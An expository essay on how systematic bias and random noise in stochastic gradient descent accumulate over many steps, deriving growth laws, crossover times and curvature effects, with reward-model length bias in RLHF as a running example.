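# Systematic bias and random noise in the drift accumulated over many SGD steps

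## Gradient steps, proxy losses and the two kinds of per-step error

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for fitting a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. It changes the weights slightly, thousands or millions of times, basing each change on a small random sample of the training data. Almost none of these changes is exactly the one that would best serve the model's intended purpose. Part of the error is random, and random errors partly cancel over a run. Another part may point in the same direction at every step, in which case it accumulates. How large each part grows, and when the second overtakes the first, matters most for long training runs.

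### One step of SGD

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data at its present weights. For a language model it is usually the average surprise at the next piece of text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. The gradient points uphill, so SGD subtracts it:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ

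Here w stands for the weights, t counts the steps up to a total of T, g is the gradient, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

The gradient over the whole training set takes too much computation to find at every step, so SGD averages the gradients of a minibatch of B randomly chosen examples. Grosse (2021) justifies this in the lecture slides *Stochasticity and Parellelism*. If each of N examples is equally likely to be picked, the expected gradient of the pick is the mean of all N gradients, which is the gradient of the full training loss. An estimate is "unbiased" if its expectation equals the quantity being estimated. Suppose four examples have gradients of 5, 1, −1 and −1 for some weight, so their mean is 1. A minibatch of one example gives the wrong sign half the time, but the average over many picks approaches 1.

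Larger minibatches make the gradient estimate less noisy. If the gradient has standard deviation s across examples, the average over B independently drawn examples has standard deviation s/√B, so a batch 100 times larger reduces the noise by a factor of 10. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, describe the same process as a series of exact downhill steps, each on the loss surface of the current minibatch, with no mention of an outside disturbance.

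The noise in real training is large. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) measured it directly for Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, on the task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers fixed one random direction in the space of weights and estimated the slope of the loss along it from two nearby points, using 200 independent minibatches at each of eight batch sizes between 2 and 256. The spread of the estimates shrank to the size of the slope itself only at a batch size of about 128 to 256. Training was unstable at smaller batch sizes.

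The gradient noise scale is a common summary of this comparison. It is the variance of the per-example gradient, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the full gradient, and it equals the batch size at which noise and signal are equal. It can be estimated without computing the full gradient. The expected squared length of the gradient on a minibatch of B examples is the squared length of the full gradient plus the summed variance divided by B, so measurements at two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applies this method to the OLMo language models with batch sizes of 1 and 64, averaging over 4,096 batches. The noise scale seems to depend more on training progress than on model size, since *OpenGNS* (2026) reports roughly equal values across model sizes at equal training loss. It is a crude guide to the largest useful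 batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that it can be orders of magnitude smaller than the directly measured value.

All these measurements compare the noise with the gradient of the training loss, so they don't show whether following that gradient improves the intended objective.

### The proxy loss and the target risk

Training minimises a proxy loss, which stands in for the target risk, the expected loss from the decisions the trained model makes in use. Developers can compute the proxy loss at every step, but they can usually only sample the target risk, late and at some expense.

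Chat models offer an example of the gap between the proxy loss and the target risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. The proxy loss is minus the average score, usually plus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The target risk is the harm to users when an answer is wrong, unhelpful or a waste of their time. Suppose the reward model slightly overvalues long answers. At every step, the update averaged over minibatches then includes a small push towards longer answers that doesn't serve users.

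Something like this happened when Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. The model's average answer on one chat test grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Longer answers could be better ones, so the doubling alone does not show a mismatch. But when the researchers scaled the reward down for answers that were long relative to others for the same prompt, the average length stayed at 1,178 tokens and the test score rose to 92.8, against 90.6 without the rescaling. The extra thousand tokens were evidently not necessary for the score. Test scores are themselves stand-ins for what users want, and they can move in opposite directions. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B without the rescaling raised its score on the same test from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its score on another from 40.1 to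 33.9.

Reward models do not always favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between an incorrect and a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Length affected the choice in all five models. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for verbosity, penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The five included the reward model that Li and colleagues used. We therefore may not be able to infer the sign of the mismatch in open-ended chat from a mismatch in mathematics answers.

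### The per-step error and its two parts

Write L for the proxy loss, R for the target risk, and ∇ for "gradient of". The per-step error is the actual weight update minus the update that would follow the gradient of the target risk:

eₜ = −ηgₜ − (−η∇R(wₜ)) = η(∇R(wₜ) − gₜ)

The bias b is the average of eₜ over repeated draws of the minibatch, with the weights held fixed. The noise is the remainder, eₜ − b, so it has mean zero. The bias equals ηβ, where the gradient bias β = ∇R(wₜ) − E[gₜ | wₜ] is the target's gradient minus the average gradient that SGD uses, and E[ · | wₜ] means the average given the current weights. The noise has standard deviation σ = ηs/√B. These quantities are vectors or matrices in general, but along any single direction in weight space they are numbers.

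Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, also write the gradient estimate as the sum of the true gradient, a bias and zero-mean noise. Their bias has the opposite sign to β because they add it to the gradient, while β is measured in the direction the weights move.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors can compare. Suppose that, at the present weights, slightly longer answers would make no difference to users, so the target has slope 0 along the "length" direction. The reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, which gives the proxy loss a slope of −0.02, so β = 0.02. With η = 0.001, s = 2 and B = 100, the bias is 0.00002 per step and the noise is 0.0002, ten times as large, which would hide the bias in any single step. A batch of 10,000 would reduce the noise to the size of the bias, and a batch containing the whole training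 set would remove the sampling noise, but the bias would stay at 0.00002 in both cases.

The word "unbiased" causes a good deal of confusion at this point, because it always means unbiased for something. The gradient bias has two parts:

β = (∇R − ∇L) + (∇L − E[g])

The second bracket is the estimator's own bias, which Grosse shows is zero for plain minibatch sampling. The first bracket is the mismatch between proxy and target. Random sampling does not reduce it, because Grosse's argument concerns only whatever loss is used for training. Optimisation theory has a parallel in a result that Ajalloeian and Stich cite. A gradient estimate from two nearby function values is biased for that function but, with suitable random smoothing, exactly unbiased for a slightly different one.

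Smaller steps do not remove the error caused by bias either. Ajalloeian and Stich bound the final error of SGD with a constant learning rate η, for functions whose slope is always steep enough relative to their height above the minimum. Their bound levels off at the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to η times the noise variance. A smaller η reduces it because chance errors have more opportunities to cancel over many short steps. The second depends on the squared size of the bias and does not change with η. Hu, Seiler and Lessard (2017), in *Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent Using Sequential Semidefinite Programs*, reach the same conclusion by a different method.

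SGD can still reach the right answer, though more slowly, if the bias is always smaller than the true gradient by a fixed factor, because the bias then shrinks as the gradient does. Top-k compression, which keeps the k largest entries of a gradient and drops the rest to reduce communication between machines, introduces this kind of bias when there is no other noise. A reward model's bias toward longer responses is unlikely to be of this kind, because nothing makes it vanish at the weights that would serve users best.

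### Where each kind of error comes from

Proxy mismatch is the most obvious source of bias, and skewed data is a similar one. If four fifths of the training questions are in English and half of the users write in Spanish, the average gradient gives the wrong weight to each group at every step, and a larger minibatch only reproduces the wrong proportions more closely. The training procedure can also add bias. For example, gradient clipping shortens unusually long gradients and so gives less weight to the examples that produce them, and deterministic rounding rounds the same small update the same way every time. Hu and colleagues also list inexact numerical solvers and sparsification (dropping entries of the gradient, as in top-k compression).

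Noise comes from the choice of minibatch and from errors in the labels. In a linear regression with random label errors, Grosse splits the gradient's variance into a part due to the labels and a part due to the choice of inputs. When the weights are correct, the input part vanishes but the label part remains, so SGD keeps jittering around them. In reinforcement learning, sampling the model's own outputs adds more noise. In GRPO, the training method that Li and colleagues started from, the model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. A different sample of answers to the same prompts therefore gives a different gradient.

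The same mistake can belong to either list, depending on whether chance enters afresh at each step. A random labelling error that comes with fresh data is noise. If the model instead sees the same training set fifty times, the wrong label is the same each time, so the error is part of the proxy loss and therefore of the bias. Similarly, a reward model fitted once to a finite sample of human choices carries the accidents of that sample through the whole run. Conversely, Hu and colleagues note that if computational errors are independent from step to step and have mean zero, the iterates behave much as they do in ordinary SGD. Ignashin and colleagues point out that the independence assumption holds when each minibatch is a fresh draw from the full data set, but fails when SGD works through a shuffled data set without repeats, because consecutive updates are then correlated.

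The bias also changes as the weights change, which is why its definition refers to the current weights. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward while training a small Llama model. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. Their explanation is that developers measure a reward model's reliance on length on one set of answers, whereas training responds to its reliance on length in the answers the trained model has since learned to give. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, reports that offline checks for length bias often failed to prevent it during training, so the developers monitored it throughout the run and recalibrated the reward model when it appeared.

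### Curvature and flat directions

An error's effect on the weights also depends on the shape of the loss. Later gradient steps tend to undo an error that moves the weights in a direction where the loss rises steeply, but they do little to correct one along a nearly flat direction.

The curvature h is the second derivative of the loss along a direction, the rate at which the slope steepens away from the bottom. At a distance x from the bottom the slope is hx, so SGD moves back by ηhx at the next step, and a displacement fades over about 1/(ηh) steps, the relaxation time. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, one for each pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are the axes of the valley, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. In a run of T steps, a direction counts as flat if ηhT is much smaller than 1, because the run ends long before a displacement fades. With η = 0.01,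 the relaxation time is 10 steps for h = 10 and a million steps for h = 0.0001, so a direction with the smaller curvature is flat for a run of 10,000 steps.

A constant bias in the gradient can make SGD diverge if the slope doesn't grow with distance from the minimum. In an example from Ajalloeian and Stich, the loss is a bowl near the origin and a straight line with slope 1 further out. If the gradient estimate is too low by 2 everywhere, the estimated slope to the right of the bowl is −1, so SGD there moves away from the minimum forever, at any learning rate.

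Most directions in a neural network's weight space are flat. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, examined a small image classifier with 410,880 weights and found only about 900 directions of high curvature, after rescaling the inputs to make the count clean. Most of the flatness comes from near-symmetries. For example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output of this type of network unchanged. Drift along such a direction does no harm by itself. But 26,748 of the flat directions in their comparison model are flat for a different reason. Moving along them does change the outputs, but only for kinds of variation that the training inputs barely contain. If users supply inputs with that variation, a direction can be flat for the proxy loss but steep for the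 target risk.

Language models show the same concentration. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) reports that 34 directions in GPT-2-Medium hold 94.5% of the Hessian's spectral energy, a measure of its total curvature. The valley is still only a local picture. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found large negative eigenvalues in a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, so the loss curves downwards along some directions and the model is not at a local minimum. The measurement used short passages from one text collection, and the paper describes it as only indicative.

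Theorists often simplify this setting to the noisy quadratic model, in which the loss is a bowl with its own curvature along each axis and every gradient has fresh zero-mean noise. The standard form of the model therefore includes noise but no bias. It is still used for language models, and *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) uses it to explain why the best batch-size rule differs between sharp and flat directions.

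### Two coins

Coin tosses illustrate the difference between random noise and systematic bias. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin T times, taking one pace right for heads and one left for tails. Their typical distance from the start grows like √T, to about 10 paces after 100 tosses and 100 after 10,000. If the coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, their average displacement to the right grows in proportion to T, from 2 paces after 100 tosses to 200 after 10,000.

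## How bias and noise add up over many steps

The coin in the last example has a constant bias, and its tosses are independent. SGD doesn't guarantee either property, but the growth laws are easiest to derive by assuming both, and the derivation shows where each one is used.

### The two growth laws

Take one direction in weight space, flat enough that later steps do not undo earlier movement. Each per-step error is the bias plus that step's noise, eₜ = b + zₜ, where b is constant and the zₜ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The accumulated drift D is the sum of T such errors. If Z stands for the sum of the noise terms, then

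D = Tb + Z

D² = T²b² + 2TbZ + Z²

Now take expectations. The first term is not random, and the middle term vanishes because Z has mean zero. The last term needs multiplying out:

Z² = Σ zₜ² + 2 Σ zᵢzⱼ

The first sum has T squares, each with expectation σ². The second runs over all pairs of different steps, and for independent errors the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations, which is zero. This leaves

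E[D²] = T²b² + Tσ²

Over T steps, a bias of b per step moves the weights a distance Tb, and noise of size σ per step typically moves them a distance σ√T. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove the noise result for whole weight vectors in *RAGEN-2*, a study of why language-model agents drift towards stock reasoning during reinforcement learning.

The two laws differ only in whether the pairs cancel. A run of T steps has T squares but T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so over many steps the pairs contribute most of the total unless they cancel. With a constant bias b, every product is b², so the total is T²b². With independent noise, the positive and negative products cancel on average, leaving only the squares.

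The argument does not require the errors to be independent. In SGD they are not, because the noise at one step depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier noise. But if each zⱼ has mean zero given everything that happened before step j, the zⱼ are called martingale differences, and the product of zⱼ with any earlier zᵢ still averages to zero. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use this property to prove both laws for a network's outputs on test examples. The mean part of the gradient moves those outputs by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and the zero-mean part moves them by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number.

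Litman and Guo present their result as good news. Features that all examples share push the weights the same way at every step, while the quirks of single examples push them in scattered directions, so a long run learns mostly the shared features. The same process is harmful when the proxy loss is wrong. If a reward model overvalues long answers, every minibatch pushes the model toward them, and under the growth laws this push accumulates in the same way as useful learning.

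If the bias and noise vary from step to step, the derivation gives E[D²] = (Σbₜ)² + Σσₜ². The biases add up before they are squared, while the noise contributes only the sum of its variances. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/t, a constant gradient bias β moves the weights by β(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows slowly but without limit and reaches 14.4β after a million steps. The noise variance, s²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) for a batch of one, never exceeds 1.65s².

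*Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters* (Vidyasagar, 2025) gives convergence conditions that weight the bias at each step by the learning rate and the variance by the learning rate squared. Both weighted sums must stay finite while the sum of the learning rates does not, so the bias must fade to zero but the variance can grow without limit. This matters for methods that estimate a slope from two function values a distance c apart, because a smaller c reduces the bias in proportion to c but raises the variance as 1/c². With a learning rate of 1/t, c can shrink like t^(−1/4). The noise variance then grows like √t, and the method still converges for suitably shaped losses.

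### The crossover step

Bias and noise contribute equally when T²b² = Tσ². Dividing both sides by Tb² gives the crossover step:

T* = σ²/b²

With b = 0.01 and σ = 1, the noise in any single step is a hundred times the bias, and T* is 10,000 steps.

| Steps | Distance due to bias (Tb) | Typical distance due to noise (σ√T) | Root-mean-square total | Chance of ending on the bias's side of the start |
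|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10.05 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 141 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,050 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the accumulated noise is normally distributed. An observer who saw only the final position could guess the sign of the bias barely better than chance after 100 steps, but after a million steps the noise hardly matters.

The shift from noise to bias is gradual. After T steps, bias accounts for a share T/(T + T*) of the expected squared displacement, where T* is the crossover step. This share is 9% at a tenth of T* and 91% at ten times T*. Over the same range, the displacement exponent c, defined by "squared displacement grows as steps to the power c", rises from near 1 to near 2. Its local value is 1 + T/(T + T*), which is 1.5 at the crossover.

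Because T* depends on the square of the ratio of noise to bias, a small bias takes many steps to overtake the noise. Reducing b from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones the crossover from 10,000 steps to a million. The coin that lands heads 51% of the time has a mean of 0.02 paces per toss and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so its crossover comes after about 2,500 tosses. For the reward model that slightly overvalues long answers, the noise was ten times the bias, so T* is only 100 steps. If both stayed constant for 10,000 steps, the bias would move the weights by 0.2 and the noise would move them by 0.02.

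### One direction at a time

A network has millions or billions of weights, and the comparison between bias and noise depends on whether σ² means the variance in all directions together or in one. Suppose the noise spreads evenly over d dimensions and its total variance is σ². Along any single direction its variance is then σ²/d. A bias has one direction by definition, and along that direction it overtakes the noise after

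σ²/(db²) = T*/d

steps. Keep b = 0.01 and a total σ of 1. In 100 dimensions the bias overtakes the noise in its own direction after 100 steps, although it needs 10,000 to match the total. In 10,000 dimensions it is level with the noise at the first step.

Distance from the starting point is therefore a poor indicator of bias. In the 10,000-dimensional case after 100 steps, the bias has moved the weights by 1 and the noise has moved them by 10, so the bias has raised the total distance only from 10 to 10.05. A plot of that distance looks like a random walk. But the noise along the biased direction is only 0.1, so projecting the movement onto that direction shows a displacement ten times the noise.

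The direction used to measure drift has to be chosen independently of the observed movement. Even under pure noise, the displacement along the line from the start to the endpoint is the full σ√T, so a direction chosen after seeing the movement will always seem to show a strong drift.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) measured a drift whose direction its experimenters could predict. The weights of a small image classifier moved towards negative values during the first 100 training steps, and under plain SGD the drift grew almost linearly. When all the weights of a layer fall together, the layer moves along a single direction, so a layer-wide score can detect the drift within so few steps. The drift also appeared when the experimenters replaced the images and labels with random numbers, so it came from the network and its training procedure. A residual network with batch normalisation, which centres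 the signals between layers, was the exception. Momentum, a running sum of past gradients that many optimisers add to SGD, sped up the drift at first, but the drift then levelled off. Linear growth therefore describes the early part of such a drift and may not continue for a whole run.

Real gradient noise is larger in some directions than in others. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives that in kernel regression, where the prediction is linear in the weights, the noise variance along a direction is proportional to the curvature there, up to constants. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) argues that the variance grows faster than linearly with curvature.

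If noise variance is proportional to curvature, a direction with curvature 0.0001 has 100,000 times less noise variance than a direction with curvature 10. The same bias would then reach its crossover 100,000 times sooner in the flatter direction, and the gap would be wider still if variance grew faster than linearly with curvature. The flatter direction also has less curvature to limit the drift that the bias causes.

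Figures that sum over all directions can hide this unevenness. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) compares minibatch noise in a ten-dimensional problem with artificial noise that has the same total variance but is spread evenly across directions. The two give matching results on such figures. But minibatch noise scatters the weights more along each of the three noisiest directions, and the excess is greatest along the noisiest. Since the total variance is the same, some of the other directions must have less noise than under the even spread, and for a bias in one of those, the formula T*/d gives too long a time.

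### Correlated noise

If an error at one step makes a similar error likely at the next, the products zᵢzⱼ no longer average to zero. Let ρₖ be the correlation between errors k steps apart. There are T − k such pairs in a run, so keeping the terms that vanished in the derivation gives

E[Z²] = σ²[T + 2 Σ (T − k)ρₖ]

For runs much longer than the memory of the errors, this is close to

E[Z²] = Tσ²(1 + 2 Σρₖ)

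The variance still grows in proportion to T, so the typical noise distance still grows as the square root of T, with a larger or smaller constant. The crossover step changes by the same factor as the variance. Suppose the correlation falls by a tenth with each step, so that ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ. The correlation time, the number of steps over which errors stay correlated, is then about 10. The variance is 19 times as large, so the typical noise distance is 4.4 times as large and the crossover step in the worked example moves from 10,000 to 190,000.

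Over spans shorter than its correlation time, correlated noise behaves like a bias. Errors with a correlation time of 10,000 steps hardly change during a run of 1,000, so the drift they cause is almost a straight line. Only a longer run, or a second run with fresh randomness, would show that the direction was random. If the correlation between errors k steps apart fades as slowly as k^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, its sum over k diverges. The squared displacement after T steps then grows like T^(2−a) however long the run lasts, which is faster than the T of independent noise but slower than the T² of a constant bias.

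Momentum reduces noise that is independent across steps but leaves a constant bias unchanged. A running average with weight β on the newest gradient and 1 − β on the old average multiplies the noise variance by β/(2 − β). With β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the noise in each update is about 14 times smaller. Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi (2026), in *Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking*, use this difference when they estimate part of a gradient from pairs of function values. In their error bound, random fluctuations are multiplied by β, while the mean bias "accumulates coherently" over the averaging window and is not. The distance between the two evaluation points, which trades noise against bias, should be chosen with this in mind.

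Averaging gradients does not reduce the noise accumulated over many steps. Each averaged update is less noisy, but consecutive averages share most of their gradients, so their noise is correlated. With ρₖ = (1 − β)ᵏ, the correlation factor is (2 − β)/β, which exactly cancels the reduction in per-step variance. In a flat direction, the run therefore drifts as far as it would without averaging, and the crossover step T* does not change. The other common form of momentum, a running sum that keeps a fraction 0.9 of its previous value, also leaves T* unchanged because it multiplies both the long-run bias and the long-run noise distance by 10.

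Negative correlations have the opposite effect, because each error partly undoes earlier ones. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compares the movement of one layer of OpenCoder, a language model for programming, with a random walk. The optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so T independent steps would move a weight about η√T. Over 1,000 steps, the layer's three weight matrices moved 0.51 to 0.67 times that distance. Over spans of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late. The benchmark is approximate, but the same approximation applies early and late, so the fall in the ratio is more reliable than either value alone.

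Squaring the late ratio gives a variance factor of 0.09. The autocorrelations would then sum to about −0.45, close to the −0.5 at which the variance would stop growing in proportion to T. Curvature and reshuffled training data can both cause steps to cancel in this way. The late ratio also limits how far the layer can have moved steadily. If all of the late movement over 25,000 steps had been in a straight line, it would have amounted to only 0.2% of η per weight per step. This tight limit on total movement does not exclude a harmful bias in a direction with little noise.

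### A bias that changes direction

Some biases persist for a while and then turn. A developer who replaces the reward model several times during a run may give each version a different error. Suppose the bias keeps its size b but takes a new, independent direction every τ steps. Within the first τ steps the displacement is Tb, as for a constant bias. After that each block of τ steps acts as one large random step of length τb, and there are T/τ of them, so

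E[D²] = (T/τ)(τb)² = Tτb²

The typical distance is b√(τT), which grows as the square root of T, as noise does. The changing bias therefore acts like extra noise with variance τb² per step. However long the run, this exceeds the ordinary noise variance σ² only if the bias keeps its direction for longer than T* = σ²/b² steps.

With b = 0.01 and σ = 1, a constant bias moves the weights by 10,000 in a million steps. If the bias changes direction every 1,000 steps, it typically moves them by 316, well below the 1,000 due to noise. If it changes direction every 100,000 steps, it typically moves them by about 3,200. These last two figures hold only if each new direction is independent of the last. If successive reward models learn from similar human choices, they may share part of their error, and the drift from that shared part grows in proportion to T. Replacing the reward model then removes only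 the part of the error that differs between versions.

Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, found that the measured exponent changed with the stage of training and the learning rate. They trained image classifiers by plain SGD and recorded the mean squared displacement of the weights over windows of 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exponent for the longer intervals within a window was above 1 early in training. After about 21,000 steps it was 0.78, meaning the displacement grew more slowly than in a random walk. At a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 throughout the first 5,000 steps. The weights moved so little at that rate that the gradient hardly changed direction, so a window of 1,000 steps covered only a straight part of the path.

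These exponents describe all movement of the weights, including useful learning, so an exponent of 2 does not indicate a harmful bias. An unusual exponent can also arise without any bias. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports that networks keep moving long after their performance has settled, and that the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of steps with an unusual exponent. It attributes this exponent to the interaction of the training settings, the structure of the gradient noise and the Hessian, with no mismatch between proxy and target.

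### The sampling error of a fixed data set

The N examples in a training set are a random sample, so their average gradient differs a little from the average over all the data they were drawn from. This difference is noise across possible training sets, but it is a bias within any one run because every pass reuses the same examples. A wrong label that recurs at every pass is one case of this.

A rough calculation shows when it starts to matter. Let s be the standard deviation of the gradient across examples, along a direction in which the true average gradient is zero. The error of the whole data set is then typically s/√N, which makes a bias of about ηs/√N per step. The minibatch noise is ηs/√B. The crossover step is the ratio of their squares:

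T* = (η²s²/B)/(η²s²/N) = N/B

N/B is the number of steps in one epoch, a single pass through the data. It doesn't depend on the learning rate or the spread of the gradients, because both cancel. With 50,000 examples and minibatches of 100, it takes 500 steps for the drift caused by the random selection of the data set to overtake the drift caused by the random selection of minibatches. After 50 epochs, the drift from the data set is about seven times as large as the drift from the minibatches, since √50 ≈ 7.

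In a single pass without repeats, treating the minibatch errors as noise or as bias gives the same distance, ηs√N/B. The errors can count as fresh noise because every minibatch is new. They can also count as a bias because their sum equals the data set's average error times the number of steps. The two calculations give different distances only when the model sees the data again, because repeated examples bring back the same errors instead of new ones.

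Litman and Guo prove a version of this for changing weights, which is harder because the trained weights depend on every example in the set. Their proof assumes that swapping two examples for fresh ones changes the relevant gradients by an amount of order 1/N. The data set's error then shifts the test outputs in proportion to T/√N along a direction that carries no real signal, while a real signal shifts them in proportion to T. The error's shift therefore shrinks relative to the signal's as the data set grows, regardless of the number of steps. The assumption seems most likely to fail where a model has memorised particular examples, since swapping one of those could change the gradients a lot.

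Repeating the experiment can separate the two sources of error. If developers train many times on the same data with different minibatch orders and average the displacements, the minibatch noise shrinks but the error from the data set remains. Averaging over runs on separately collected data sets shrinks both. A mismatch between proxy and target, such as a preference for long answers that every group of human raters shares, would remain even then. For a reward model fitted once to a sample of human choices, developers would repeat the experiment by collecting new choices and fitting the model again.

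### Rare and very large errors

The square-root law requires σ² to be finite. Even then, it describes an average over runs, which can differ greatly from a typical run. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-million chance of an error of size 1,000, with random sign, and otherwise has no error. The variance per step is 1, so the root-mean-square displacement after 10,000 steps is 100. But 99% of runs have no error in that time and do not move, and nearly all the rest move by 1,000. A single run comes to resemble the formula only over many millions of steps.

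The square-root law fails when the errors have heavier tails. In a Lévy stable distribution with a tail index α below 2, the probability of an error larger than x falls off as x^(−α), so slowly that the variance is infinite. The sum of T independent errors then typically grows as T^(1/α) instead of √T, because the few largest errors dominate it. Chen and colleagues fitted this distribution to their networks' minibatch gradients and found an index of about 1.47 for the main part of training. At that index, a million steps of noise would move the weights about 12,000 times the typical single error, compared with 1,000 times under the square-root law. A bias one hundredth the size of the typical error would need about two million steps to overtake the noise, compared with 10,000 under the square-root law.

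The fit does not establish that SGD behaves this way. Chen and colleagues fitted gradient values, which include the mean gradient as well as the noise, and pooled many weights. A mixture of weights with large and small gradients can look heavy-tailed even if each weight's noise follows a bell curve. The fitted index also rose during training, from 1.09 in the first 1,000 steps to 1.58 at the end.

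*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise across minibatches in a small language model trained on web text. The typical size of the noise rose in proportion to the gradient, so a single σ for a whole run is at best an average. However, the variance is strictly finite, because a finite training set has a largest per-example gradient at any given weights. Heavy tails can therefore break the square-root law mainly over spans too short to include the rarest examples many times. An optimiser that limits the size of each update also removes the largest errors, but it may introduce a bias, as gradient clipping can.

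### What "systematic" has to mean

Defining bias as the average error over repeated minibatches, with the weights held fixed, is enough for one step but does not determine how the error accumulates over many. A bias that changes direction every thousand steps is still bias at each step, but over a million steps it accumulates like noise. The error from using a fixed data set is bias if we imagine repeating the step with new minibatches from that data set, and noise if we imagine repeating it with new data.

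A usable definition of systematic drift has to specify the number of steps T, what stays fixed (perhaps the data set and the reward model) and what varies (perhaps the minibatches). The systematic part is the drift accumulated over T steps, averaged over the things that vary, and the noise is the scatter around that average. "Systematic across minibatches over 10,000 steps" is then a testable claim. Calling the drift "systematic" without these details leaves open whether a new random seed, a new data set or a longer run would remove the error.

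Whether an error is called bias or noise can affect how it is remedied. Wang and colleagues divide each update of a language-model agent into useful signal, sampling noise and what they call regularisation noise, which comes from terms that keep the model close to a reference model and keep its answers varied. They sorted prompts into six groups by how much the reward differed between answers to the same prompt. The gradient from the task grew with that difference, but the gradient from the regularisation terms was about the same size in every group.

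By the definition above, a pull that acts the same way on every prompt is a bias with respect to the task, at least until the model nears the point it is being pulled towards. Their random-walk theorem covers only independent errors with mean zero, so it would underestimate the drift from such a pull, and larger batches would not reduce that drift. Wang and colleagues instead drop the prompts whose rewards hardly differ. In one comparison, this raised the task score from 0.17 to 0.38 and kept training from collapsing, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from weakening the pull and how much from a cleaner task signal.

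## Movement along flat directions of the loss

Along a direction with curvature h, each step removes a fraction ηh of the accumulated displacement, so the effects of bias and noise both eventually level off. Both growth laws omit this removal, but in a nearly flat direction the leveling off can take longer than the whole run.

### The growth laws with curvature

Let x be the distance along one direction from the point where the target risk is lowest. Suppose the risk rises from there as ½hx², so its slope is hx. The gradient that SGD uses is lower than this by β on average, and one step is

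xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(hxₜ − β) + zₜ = (1 − ηh)xₜ + ηβ + zₜ

where zₜ is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² = η²s²/B.

Start at x = 0. After T steps, the push from the last step still has its full size ηβ, the push from the step before has shrunk to ηβ(1 − ηh), and so on back to the first. Adding up this geometric series gives the mean displacement:

E[x_T] = (β/h)(1 − (1 − ηh)^T)

For the noise, each step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²s²/B. The variance V stops changing when V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²/B, so its limit is

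V = ηs²/(B·h(2 − ηh))

After T steps it has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^(2T) of that limit. These limits exist only if ηh is between 0 and 2. When ηh is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the displacement it was correcting, so x diverges.

When T is much shorter than the relaxation time 1/(ηh), the factor (1 − ηh)^T is close to 1 − ηhT. The mean displacement is then close to ηβT, which is Tb, and the variance is close to Tσ², so both growth laws hold approximately. At a tenth of the relaxation time, the mean displacement and the standard deviation are both about 5% smaller than these laws predict, and at one relaxation time they are more than a third smaller.

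The limit β/h is the distance between the minimum of the proxy loss and the minimum of the target risk. The bias moves the weights to the proxy minimum, where the average update is zero and the drift stops. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

### Whether bias or noise is larger in the end

With η = 0.1, h = 0.001, β = 0.01, s = 1 and B = 1, the bias is 0.001 per step, the noise is 0.1 per step, and both T* and the relaxation time are 10,000 steps.

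| Steps | Displacement due to bias | The same without curvature | Typical displacement due to noise | The same without curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 7.1 | 32 |

The bias settles at 10 and the noise at about 7. Dividing the squares of the two limits gives the general condition:

(β/h)²/V = (2 − ηh)/(ηhT*)

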